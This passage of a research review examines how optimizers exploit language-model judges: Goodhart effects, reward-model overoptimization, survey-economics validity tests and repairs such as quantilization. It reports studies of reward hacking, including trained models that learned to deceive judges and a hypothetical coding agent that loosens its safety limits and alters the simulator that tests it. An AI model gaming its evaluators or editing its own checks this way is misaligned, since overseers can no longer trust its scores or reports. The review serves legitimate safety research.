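*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for an optimizer that picks at random among outcomes scoring above some threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average for all outcomes. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

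They also studied a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model to score well often penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. When the error in the scores is heavy-tailed, a model can greatly raise its average score by very occasionally giving a reply whose score is far too high. This barely changes the KL divergence, so the penalty doesn't prevent it.

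Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open-source reward models, which are trained to score replies, and found them broadly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but both models were small, and the researchers think real errors probably aren't independent of true value. Ratings with a fixed maximum rule out very large errors but produce ties at the top.

### Weak response to amount

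Suppose every life saved is equally valuable, but the judge gives an outcome that saves n lives a score of n^0.2. Some models had exponents of about this size when they rated sums of money one at a time, though nobody has measured one for lives saved. If the outcomes differ only in n, this distortion does no harm. Saving 1,000 lives scores 3.98 and saving 100 scores 2.51, so the optimizer still makes the right choice. Problems arise when the optimizer adds scores or averages them by probability, because it then treats differences between scores as differences in value.

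Imagine a budget of £1 million and two programmes, one that saves lives for £1,000 each and another that saves them for £10,000 each. Spending everything on the cheaper programme would save 1,000 people. But suppose the judge scores each programme separately and the optimizer maximizes the sum. If the cheaper programme saves a lives and the dearer one saves b, the optimizer maximizes

a^0.2 + b^0.2, subject to 1,000a + 10,000b = 1,000,000.

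The score is highest when an extra pound adds the same amount to it in either programme, which requires b/a = (1/10)^1.25, or about 0.056. The optimizer therefore saves about 640 people through the cheaper programme and 36 through the more expensive one. This split scores 5.69 but saves only 676 people, while the plan that saves 1,000 scores 3.98.

The result gets worse as the optimizer finds more options. If it finds eight more programmes that cost £10,000 per life saved, it spreads the money over all ten and saves only about 248 people, because the first few lives saved by any new programme add a lot to the score.

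Adding separate scores also favours small projects over large ones. Four rescues of one person each score 4.0 in total, more than the 3.98 for a single programme that saves 1,000 people. The optimizer could raise its score without changing anything in the world by listing that programme as 1,000 separate rescues, for a total of 1,000 points. Economists use the adding-up test to check for the same inconsistency in people's answers.

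These failures disappear if the judge scores each complete plan as one outcome, because 676 lives then score 3.68 and 1,000 lives score 3.98. The problem with gambles remains. Saving 10 people for certain scores 1.58, while an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody has an expected score of 1.26, although it saves 50 people on average. The optimizer would choose the certain rescue unless the gamble offered an even chance of saving more than 320. Some people might also prefer the certain rescue, but the optimizer's choice comes from the shape of the rating curve, not from anyone's attitude to risk.

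### Descriptions written to score well

Researchers usually choose the wording of the outcome descriptions they show to a model. An optimizer that also writes the descriptions can try many wordings and keep the one that scores best. This inflates the scores, but it doesn't always lead to a worse choice.

Optimizing over wordings can inflate the scores of outcomes while making the choice between them more accurate. Suppose outcome A is truly worth 60 and outcome B 55, and each wording adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. With one wording each, B scores higher than A about 36% of the time. If the optimizer tries 100 wordings of each outcome and keeps the highest score for each, both scores rise by about 25 points on average, but B scores higher only about 20% of the time, because the highest of 100 scores varies less than a single score does.

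The choice gets worse when wording affects some outcomes more than others. For example, A might be a number of cataract operations, which leaves little room for rhetoric, and B a more harmonious society. If A's wordings vary by 2 points and B's by 10, the best of 100 wordings scores about 65 for A and about 80 for B. B then wins nearly always, compared with about 31% of the time with a single wording of each. The optimizer could produce the same result by optimizing B's description more than A's.

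The hotel study showed how much a more attractive description can add to a score. Even a small effect can matter if the judge also responds weakly to amount. With an exponent of 0.2, wording that raises a score by 20% has the same effect as saving 2.5 times as many lives, since 1.2⁵ is about 2.5. Improving a paragraph is usually easier for an optimizer than saving that many more people.

There is some evidence that optimizers find such shortcuts unprompted. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes an optimizer that found its judge's sensitivity to particular keywords, though nothing in the record of earlier revisions pointed to it. Copying the judge's phrasing was an easier way to score well than doing the task precisely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of similar failures, cites another of Wahi's results, from 47 contract-analysis cases.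 The pass rate was 100% when the system exploited the evaluation and 68.1% when it didn't.

### Overstated payments

Overstating every payment by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, however widely the optimizer searches. Similarly, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in a judge's scores cannot make true quality fall while the scores rise.

The ratio H of stated to actual payment varied widely between experiments, so an optimizer that ranks programmes by stated payment will favour those with a high H. Suppose the median programme is worth $20 to a household, the median H is 1.4, and the two vary independently. Suppose also that the natural logarithm of each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8. About a tenth of programmes then have an H above 3.9, which roughly matches the pooled experiments.

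Among 100 such programmes, the highest stated value is typically about $480, and the real value of that programme is about $83. Its H is about 5.8, four times the typical figure. This is the optimizer's curse again, with errors that multiply instead of adding. The search still helps, since $83 is much better than $20. But if the programme costs each household $200, the optimizer will approve it and leave people worse off. The pooled experiments covered many goods and methods, so H may vary less within a single well-designed survey, which would make the problem smaller.

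### A small bias in the wrong place

People often call something good because of what it usually leads to. Van Roy (2025) shows in his lecture notes *Reward Learning* that a reward giving even slight credit on this basis can lead an optimizer to the worst possible behaviour. His example has a waiting state, a preparatory state that carries a penalty, and a goal.

Suppose each cycle consists of an average of 100 days of waiting, one day of preparation with a value of −1, and one day at the goal with a value of 200. Repeating the cycle yields (200 − 1)/102, or about 1.95 a day. Now suppose the designer, knowing that preparation leads to the goal, scores each day of preparation as 10 instead of −1. Repeating the cycle then scores (200 + 10)/102, or about 2.1 a day, while preparing forever scores 10 a day. The optimizer therefore prepares forever, which has a true value of −1 a day, the worst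 result available.

Van Roy cites a 2017 case in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. People compared short clips of play, and the researchers fitted a reward to those comparisons. Players have to climb a ladder to reach a key, so people probably preferred clips in which the character was getting closer to the key. The trained program climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

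A judge model could make the same mistake. If someone asks how good it is that a country has trained 1,000 more doctors, a sensible answer takes into account the patients they will treat. An optimizer rewarded according to such answers might keep training doctors and never open a clinic. The judge can avoid this if the description it is given covers everything that happened, including whether any patients were treated.

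### Experiments on learned rewards

Gao and colleagues measured how optimizing a learned score affects true value. Human ratings are expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels, then optimized a language model's replies against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies with higher proxy scores.

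With both methods, the gold model's score for the replies rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

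Normally distributed random error can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with that kind of error the score would keep rising. The researchers think the main cause is that optimization produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping optimization early.

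These experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that raters' labels can also differ from what people intend, and that their set-up doesn't capture this error. Scope insensitivity and hypothetical bias, which worry survey researchers, are errors of this kind. A gold model trained on people's answers would have the same errors, so an optimizer could exploit them without lowering the gold score, and the experiment could miss them.

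Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found over-optimization in methods that train the language model on preference data without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched up to 8,192 replies per question and recorded the highest average gold score reached during the search.

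This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a simplified model in which the true values of replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true value can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given question. Beyond a certain point, a larger K is no use without more data, so the designer should let K grow only about as fast as log(pM).

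More data therefore supports more search, but with steeply diminishing returns. Ignoring the constants, the formula implies that doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would require 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons. The shape of the curve is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well. The result also concerns proxies trained on comparisons, whereas a large language model's judgments draw on much other knowledge too.

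### Language models as judges

A judge can agree fairly well with reference ratings overall and still be poor at picking the best reply. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the highest-scoring reply gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best reply would have given.

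Much of the correlation came from differences between questions, since some questions had good replies throughout and others had bad ones. Among replies to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same question tied 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which reply was better, instead of scoring each one separately, raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflated these figures, but the comparison suggests that GPT-5 could detect differences that its separate scores did not show.

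Landesberg studied a single choice among existing replies. Training applies more pressure, because the model learns from each score and can develop new ways to raise its scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train other models. When the judges scored replies without reasoning first, their scores rose during training while the gold judge's scores began to fall, as in the 2022 experiments.

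Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high ratings from the gold judge, but they had learned to write replies that deceived judges instead of doing what the user asked. The replies also deceived GPT-4.1, the standard judge in a public test of creative writing, where a model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges had differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of replies, so that comparison was a poor guide to what would happen in training.

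Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met and calculated the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

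| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

So with the weak judge, error made up a growing share of the new gains. True quality eventually fell too. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

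Optimization produced more of the same mistakes instead of new kinds. Throughout training, the judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or addressed the right topic without making the right claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in similar proportions for both.

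The rubrics also left out things that mattered, much as the wish in Yudkowsky's burning-building story did. The stronger judge applied the criteria fairly well, but that didn't solve this problem. When capable judges rated the answers without a rubric, they preferred those from the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### How much search a judge can withstand

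A value function could meet Barnett's standard of human-level judgment and still be badly wrong about strange outcomes. An optimizer favours whatever outcomes the function overrates, and a more powerful optimizer can reach more of them, so a function that was good enough for a weak optimizer may fail with a strong one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare a capable system that maximizes the wrong objective with an untrained one that acts at random. An untrained robot falls over and does little damage, while a highly capable one might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They also describe a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and has to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator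 meant to test its code. A designer could rule out either trick after noticing it, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

The theorem sets a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent. In a simple case where each outcome is either safe or unsafe, that minimum is

(1/p) · D,

where p is the probability that a given outcome is attainable. D measures how far the designer's required rate of safe results exceeds the share of outcomes that are safe. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the designer requires a safe result at least half the time, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 9 bits, and the objective needs at least 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. A large language model is bigger than that, though only some of what it stores concerns human preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect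 the real requirement to be vastly larger, since it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome for the coding agent.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Learning that it is bad to burn down one hospital would then not help in judging whether it is bad to burn down the next. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the value of one group still gives no information about the value of another. This is a serious limitation for language models, which people want to use as judges because they can apply what they have learned to new cases. Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalization would help enough. The theorem states the danger precisely, but it can't show how well a judge model generalizes to strange outcomes.

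Defenders of the proposal can reply that an imperfect judge is good enough if the search is limited, and that better judges allow more search. The experiments support both points. In Gao and colleagues' results, true value rose before it fell, and Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge was still producing improvements at the end of training. Marklund and colleagues also proved a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information about the designer's preferences can do better than acting without information, if it is optimized weakly enough.

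That result shows that a suitable objective and level of optimization exist, but not whether a particular judge is suitable or how hard to optimize against it. The researchers could find the peak because they had a gold model or a panel to consult. A designer scoring unfamiliar futures would have no gold model, and could not rely on the judge's own score instead. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that score kept rising until training was nearly over, long after the panel's score had peaked.

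The 8-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' study deceived much larger judges because it had many attempts to find a weakness. This suggests that intelligence alone doesn't make a judge hard to exploit, though defenders cited it as a language model's advantage over a stranger on the phone.

The reply works best for modest uses. If people propose a dozen familiar plans and describe them fairly, a reasonably accurate judge will usually help them choose, even if its scores are too high. The argument against the proposal is stronger when the optimizer generates the plans and their descriptions and receives a score after each attempt. The training experiments come closer to those conditions, but they all concern replies to users. Nobody has measured how quickly a judge's judgments of states of the world become unreliable under the same optimization.

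## Tests and repairs from survey practice

The researchers who found that a judge model's scores drifted away from true quality could check them against a better judge. Survey economists have never had one, because nobody can observe what an intact coastline is worth to a person who will never see it. They have instead developed tests that don't require knowing the right answers, and several repairs for answers that fail. Both are easy to try on a language model, but economists did not design them to withstand optimization.

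### Testing answers without a key

Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, compare a valuation study to an archer. Reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster, which is a matter of variance, and validity is whether they cluster around the bull's-eye, which is a matter of bias. The bull's-eye is a person's true willingness to pay, the sum that would leave them indifferent. Researchers can't observe it because indifference is a state of mind.

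Researchers can check reliability by repeating a survey. According to the OECD chapter, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions is generally between 0.5 and 0.9. When researchers gave the *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire to a new sample two years later, the equations that predicted people's answers were almost identical. Bishop and Boyle warn that a very noisy survey can pass such a check, because wide margins of error make it hard to show that two results differ. A sound survey can fail the check if circumstances have changed since the first round. The estimated cost of an oil spill to the Spanish public was lower in 2009 than in 2006, probably because Spain was in a deep recession by then.

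Validity is harder to check, and economists look for three kinds of evidence. Content validity is whether the questionnaire and the rest of the procedure are suited to measuring the value, which researchers judge from pilots, focus groups and experience. Construct validity is whether the answers relate to other things as they should. For example, fewer people should vote for a programme as its cost rises (theoretical validity), and two methods of measuring the same value should agree (convergent validity). Criterion validity is whether the answers agree with a measure that economists already trust, such as what people pay in a real sale. The experiments on hypothetical bias test criterion validity.

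Bishop and Boyle caution that agreement between two methods doesn't prove either one right, because both could be biased in the same direction. If the methods disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong.

### A water-quality referendum for six models

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this framework to language models. They used a 2023 survey by Christian Vossler, Kling and four others, in which households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins voted on policies to improve their rivers. The survey graded water on six levels, from a natural state (Level 1) to extreme degradation (Level 6). Under each policy, every household would pay a yearly tax for five years. Alexander and Kling kept the survey's wording but left out the scale's published name to make the models less likely to recall the original study.

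The researchers combined three improvements with three regions to make nine scenarios. One improvement raised all waters by one level, another brought them all up to at least Level 3, and the most ambitious brought them all up to at least Level 2. The region was the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the whole study area, which was about 25 times larger and included the household's home. They told each model that it was advising a family of four with an income of $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. The model could reason freely but had to end with a yes or no vote. Six models voted ten times on each scenario at each income and at each of ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, for a total of 16,200 votes.

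The simplest test of theory is whether support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed it in the first round, voting yes all 600 times for a family on $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when voting on the distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any tax level for the family's own watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had clear demand curves, voting yes 0% and 8% of the time at $3,000.

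Alexander and Kling estimated each model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes. They used these estimates to check three more predictions. The Level 2 policy includes everything in the Level 3 policy, so it should be worth at least as much. The only violation, by Haiku, was small enough to be noise. A distant watershed should be worth less to the family than its own, and it was in all 33 comparisons that they could score. Richer families should pay more, and willingness to pay never fell with income in 69 comparisons. Many of these tests were easy to pass, because the highest tax was $3,000 and several models never reached their limit.

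The spatial test was harder. The whole region contains the family's watershed, so cleaning the region should be worth at least as much as cleaning the watershed. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra, the two newest models, passed every comparison scored and therefore passed all the tests of theory.

Their numbers were still far from people's. Alexander and Kling also fitted a curve to the votes, in which the probability of a yes at tax t is

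P(yes at t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − βt))).

The probability is one half when t = α/β, and this value of t serves as a second estimate of willingness to pay. The table gives these estimates in dollars a year for a family with an income of $75,000, along with the averages from the human survey.

| Improvement | Sonnet 5, own watershed | Sonnet 5, whole region | Terra, own watershed | Terra, whole region | People, own watershed | People, whole region |
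|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level better | 1,155 | 1,463 | 1,623 | 2,066 | 316 | 300 |
| At least Level 3 | 1,220 | 1,058 | 1,184 | 1,747 | 217 | 207 |
| At least Level 2 | 1,808 | 1,753 | 3,156 | 3,156 | 492 | 463 |

Across all nine scenarios, Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. The models' estimates also rose too fast with income. Between $35,000 and $75,000, a 1% rise in income raised them by 1.0 to 2.2%, whereas the increase in surveys of people is usually well under 1%.

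The table also shows that a small increase in value is enough to pass the spatial test. For the one-level improvement, both models' values are about 27% higher for a region 25 times as large, or roughly 5% higher per doubling, similar to the response in the wilderness survey. Sonnet 5's two small reversals are within sampling error. The human averages don't rise with region size, although the comparison is approximate because respondents' own watersheds varied in size. A family might reasonably care most about the water near its home. To find out whether 27% is enough, researchers would have to run an adding-up test by asking what the rest of the region is worth once the family's own watershed is clean.

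The older models did worse when Alexander and Kling changed the format. In an earlier round, they had asked four models for the highest tax a family earning $100,000 should accept. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet both models usually voted for a $3,000 tax on a family with less money. A lean towards "yes" could partly explain this, since Alexander and Kling always listed "No" first and have not yet tried the opposite order. Such a lean might account for the flat curves, but it would mostly shift the level of a falling curve.

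### Advice that can be mistaken

Alexander and Kling made the model an adviser because a failed test is then easier to interpret. A person who would pay less for a larger clean-up may have misunderstood the question or not cared about the difference. But if an adviser tells a family to pay less for the larger clean-up, even though it includes everything in the smaller one, the advice is a mistake. The tests then measure the model's competence, and the designer doesn't have to decide whether it has preferences of its own.

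Asking a model to advise a family is better than asking what it prefers, but the advice reflects an outcome's value to that family alone. An adviser should value a distant river less if the family does, but a value function meant to reflect everyone's interests shouldn't give a river a lower score because it is far from one particular home. Instead of testing whether value falls with distance, a designer would have to check that the score stays the same when only the location of the family's home changes.

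Alexander and Kling stress that passing the tests shows only that a model's answers are coherent. A model could pass with a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant places. Suppose it accepted a tax of up to 2% of income for any region that includes the home and up to 1% for any other. Its support would fall as the tax rose, the highest tax it accepted would rise with income, and it would value distant water less and never value a part above the whole. It would pass every test of theory in the study even though the rule ignores how clean the water would become, because the scope tests only require the larger good to be worth at least as much as the smaller one. Models may also have been trained on economics papers that describe which answers pass the tests.

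These tests are especially useful with an optimizer because they need no answer key, so a designer can run them on the winning plan itself, however strange it is. If the plan is meant to save a million people, the designer can change the number to half a million and see whether the score falls by a sensible amount. A plan that scored well because of a phrase rather than the lives saved should fail. But if the optimizer learns that plans must pass the tests, it will look for overrated plans that pass, so the designer should keep some of the tests out of its reach.

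### Warnings

Economists call a warning about hypothetical bias "cheap talk". Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, reported experiments in which groups voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a cause. If a majority voted yes, everyone had to pay in the real version and nobody paid in the hypothetical one. In another hypothetical version, the experimenter first spent about five minutes reading a script that described the bias, discussed why it might occur, and asked people to vote as if the money were real. The table gives the share who voted yes.

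| Cause | Hypothetical | Hypothetical with warning | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature reserves in Georgia | 42.6% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| A guide to testing polluted wells in Albuquerque | 46.4% | 34.5% | 29.7% |
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| A walking and cycling path in Atlanta | 21.6% | not tried | 24.5% |

The warning brought hypothetical votes close to real ones for all three causes where there was a bias. The groups that heard it were small, with 33 people in the rainforest experiment, so a fair-sized gap could have gone undetected. Practice worked about as well as the warning. People who had voted on one cause hypothetically and then with real money later voted hypothetically on a second cause much as others voted on it with real money.

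Later results were less impressive. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that warnings lower stated values by about 20% on average. A cut of that size would reduce a typical overstatement of 40% to 12%, but someone who overstates fourfold would still name more than three times what they would pay. Warnings did work better where the bias was larger. That helps against an optimizer, because larger cuts to the most exaggerated values reduce the advantage of exaggerated options, while a uniform cut would not.

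There is little evidence on whether warnings work on models. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tried rewording questions to models that stand in for survey respondents, and noted that researchers know little about how framing affects a model's tendency to give socially approved answers. The nearest thing to cheap talk is Raiyan's experiment, in which telling models about the pull of a named victim widened the gap it was meant to close. A warning also covers only the biases its designer knows about, so an optimizer would favour plans that exploit the others.

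### Certainty questions

Another repair is to ask people, after the valuation question, how sure they are that they would really pay, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 10. The analyst then counts an unsure "yes" as a "no". If 60 people in 100 vote yes but 20 of them rate their certainty below a cutoff of 8, support falls to 40%.

Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that adjusting answers for respondents' stated certainty works better than cheap talk and can remove hypothetical bias entirely. It can also overcorrect. The result depends on the certainty cutoff, and researchers can only find the right one by comparing the answers with real payments. For a good that nobody can buy, they have to borrow a cutoff from another good and hope that it applies.

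People who are more confident of their answers also seem to respond properly to amount. The OECD chapter describes a survey by Anna Alberini and colleagues on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying over the next ten years by 1 in 1,000 or by 5 in 1,000. In theory, the larger reduction should be worth about five times as much. Showing people grids of coloured squares helped them understand the risks, but even those who passed a comprehension test did not respond in proportion. The more confident respondents would pay 3.3 times as much for the larger reduction in Canada and 8.9 times as much in the United States, neither reliably different from 5. The less confident would pay about twice as much in both countries.

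Designers can measure a model's certainty by asking the model for it, reading the probability of each answer, or repeating the question. None of these methods will help when a model is consistently wrong. Haiku's 600 identical votes would have passed any filter based on repetition, although price had no effect on them. GPT-4o mini, whose votes varied slightly at high prices, would have looked less reliable. An optimizer that has to satisfy a certainty filter will search for plans that the judge confidently overrates. The filter still makes the search harder, because it rules out plans that score well only on a lucky attempt.

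### Comparison, reasoning and averaging

To help people respond to the amount of a good, the OECD chapter recommends asking about the larger good first and then having people divide their payment among its parts, so that the parts add up to the whole. It also advises presenting policies as they will occur, alone if the government is considering one and together if it is considering several.

Side-by-side comparison made two models' ratings of money nearly proportional to the amount, as described earlier, but it still left the named child rated above the crowd. An optimizer that chooses the alternatives could also raise a mediocre plan's score by surrounding it with terrible ones. The designer can prevent this by having the judge compare every plan with the same fixed set of reference outcomes. The set has to cover the full range of outcomes the optimizer might consider. If the best reference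 outcome saves 10,000 people, a plan that saves a million and one that saves a billion will both simply rank above it.

In a study by Dale Whittington and colleagues, people who had 24 hours to think about a survey were willing to pay less. But reasoning multiplied the models' answers to Alexander and Kling's open-ended questions, by 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o. We can't tell from the answers whether the amounts were too low before reasoning or too high after it.

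A designer can go further and prescribe what the model should reason about. Raiyan's instruction to consider lives saved per dollar closed the gap between the named child and the group, but only by giving the model much of the answer. Prescribed reasoning is reliable where the designer already knows what matters, and in those cases the designer is writing part of the value function by hand. An optimizer will then find plans that do well on the prescribed considerations and badly on the ones left out.

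Averaging a model's scores over several wordings of a question removes some of the error. Suppose an optimizer searches 10,000 equally good outcomes, and the wording shifts each outcome's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. With a single wording, the winner's score will be about 39 points too high. Averaging over 25 wordings reduces that to about 8. But averaging doesn't remove a bias common to every wording, and with less random error, the outcomes that benefit from that bias will win more often.

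Repeated questions can also show where judgments are unreliable. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* proposes asking each respondent several valuation questions in one survey to measure that person's reliability. Researchers could similarly ask a judge model several questions about each outcome and send outcomes with widely scattered scores to a human reviewer.

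### Correcting scores by a known curve

If a bias follows a known formula, the designer can try to reverse it. Suppose a judge's score for an amount x is

v = βx^ρ.

The designer can recover the amount from the score with

x = (v/β)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 0.2 and β = 1, this means raising each score to the fifth power. The correction would fix both examples from the previous section. The optimizer would spend the whole budget on the cheaper programme, and it would choose a 50% chance of saving 100 people over saving 10 for certain. The correction would not change which plan scores highest when the judge rates complete plans with certain results, because raising scores to a power preserves their order.

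The correction also magnifies every other error. A flattering description that raises a score by 10% raises the corrected score by 61%, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. The designer also has to know the exponent. If it is 0.16 and the designer assumes 0.2, a plan that saves 1,000 people appears to save 251, and one that saves a million appears to save 63,000. For a single model, the exponent for money ranged from under 0.2 to nearly 1 depending on what else was in the prompt, so an optimizer that controls the prompt partly controls the exponent. If errors in the original scores follow a bell curve, raising the scores to the fifth power gives the errors a heavy tail, which makes searching over many plans much more dangerous.

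Dividing stated payments by a standard factor has similar problems. According to the OECD chapter, most estimates of the ratio of stated to actual payment in a 1997 review fell between 1.3 and 14. In Cummings and Osborne's experiments, hypothetical support was about 1.4 to 1.7 times real support for three causes but slightly below real support for the path in Atlanta. Dividing support for the path by 1.55 would predict that 14% would vote yes with real money, but 24.5% did. Cummings and Osborne noted that the path was a more local cause than the others, but said they had no good reason to think this explained the difference. Without an explanation, we can't tell which other goods need no correction. If a designer halved every score, goods with a ratio near 14 would still be overvalued about sevenfold, and an optimizer would favour them.

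Examples in the prompt can also adjust the level of a model's valuations. Reusens and colleagues found that models valued hotel features more highly when the prompt included a history of expensive choices or described a business traveller, and less highly when it included cheap choices or described a student. A designer could use this to match the models' average valuations to those of hotel guests. But outcomes that nobody has ever bought have no record of choices to draw the examples from.

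### Limits on the optimizer

All these repairs are meant to improve the score, but a designer can also change how the optimizer uses it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a method called quantilization. The designer starts with a source of plans that are usually safe, such as those competent people would propose. The system ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best.

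This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the judge. If the source produces a particular plan with probability p, the system chooses it with probability at most p/q, however highly the judge rates it. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a plan drawn at random from the source. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous and the judge rates it highest. An optimizer that takes the best of several million plans will probably choose a disastrous one. A system that picks at random from the top 1% will choose one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The KL penalty described earlier doesn't give this protection, because it allows a very rare plan to become thousands of times more common.

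Choosing at random from the top 1% of outcomes is safer than taking the best-scoring one, but it can lower quality. In the earlier example with bell-shaped errors, the best-scoring of 10,000 outcomes had an average true value of 2.7, while a random choice from the top 1% averages about 1.9. With heavy-tailed errors the random choice does better, averaging about 0.2 against 0.03, though both values are low. The risk adds up with repeated use, and the guarantee allows up to one disaster on average over 10,000 such choices. The guarantee also depends on how often the source of proposals produces disastrous ones. People's own proposals are a reasonable starting point for familiar decisions, but no one knows how often a plausible proposal is disastrous when it would reshape the world in ways nobody has tried.

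Another approach is to use several judges and penalize disagreement, for example by scoring each plan as

average score − λ × standard deviation,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If three judges give plan A 78, 80 and 82, and plan B 100, 98 and 54, then B has the higher average, 84 against 80. With λ = 0.5, A scores 79 and B scores 71. The penalty works against plans that fool one or two judges. It has no effect on a plan that fools all three equally, and language models have learned from much the same text. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, replies that had evolved to deceive one judge also deceived GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Penalizing disagreement also counts against unfamiliar plans that are really good, which may be an acceptable loss.

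A fresh review of the winners directly addresses the optimizer's curse. After the search, a new judge scores the best few plans from new descriptions that the optimizer did not write. If the new judge's errors are independent of the first judge's, the first judge's errors don't inflate the new score. In the earlier example, the winner among 100 outcomes scored 3.5 but was worth 1.8, and such a judge would give it 1.8 on average. This is probably the best value of the three methods, because even an expensive human review is affordable for ten plans. It has to remain a final check, because if the optimizer uses the result to search again, it can exploit the new judge's errors too.

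### The economist's theory

Critics object that tests of this kind impose a theory of values more than they discover values. Spash (2008), in *Contingent Valuation Design and Data Treatment*, argued that contingent valuation had excluded whole areas of evidence by design. Survey designers treated respondents who didn't behave like ideal rational agents as a problem to solve, or analysts removed their answers. Someone who refuses to put a price on a species may be expressing a conviction, but analysts usually classify the refusal as a protest.

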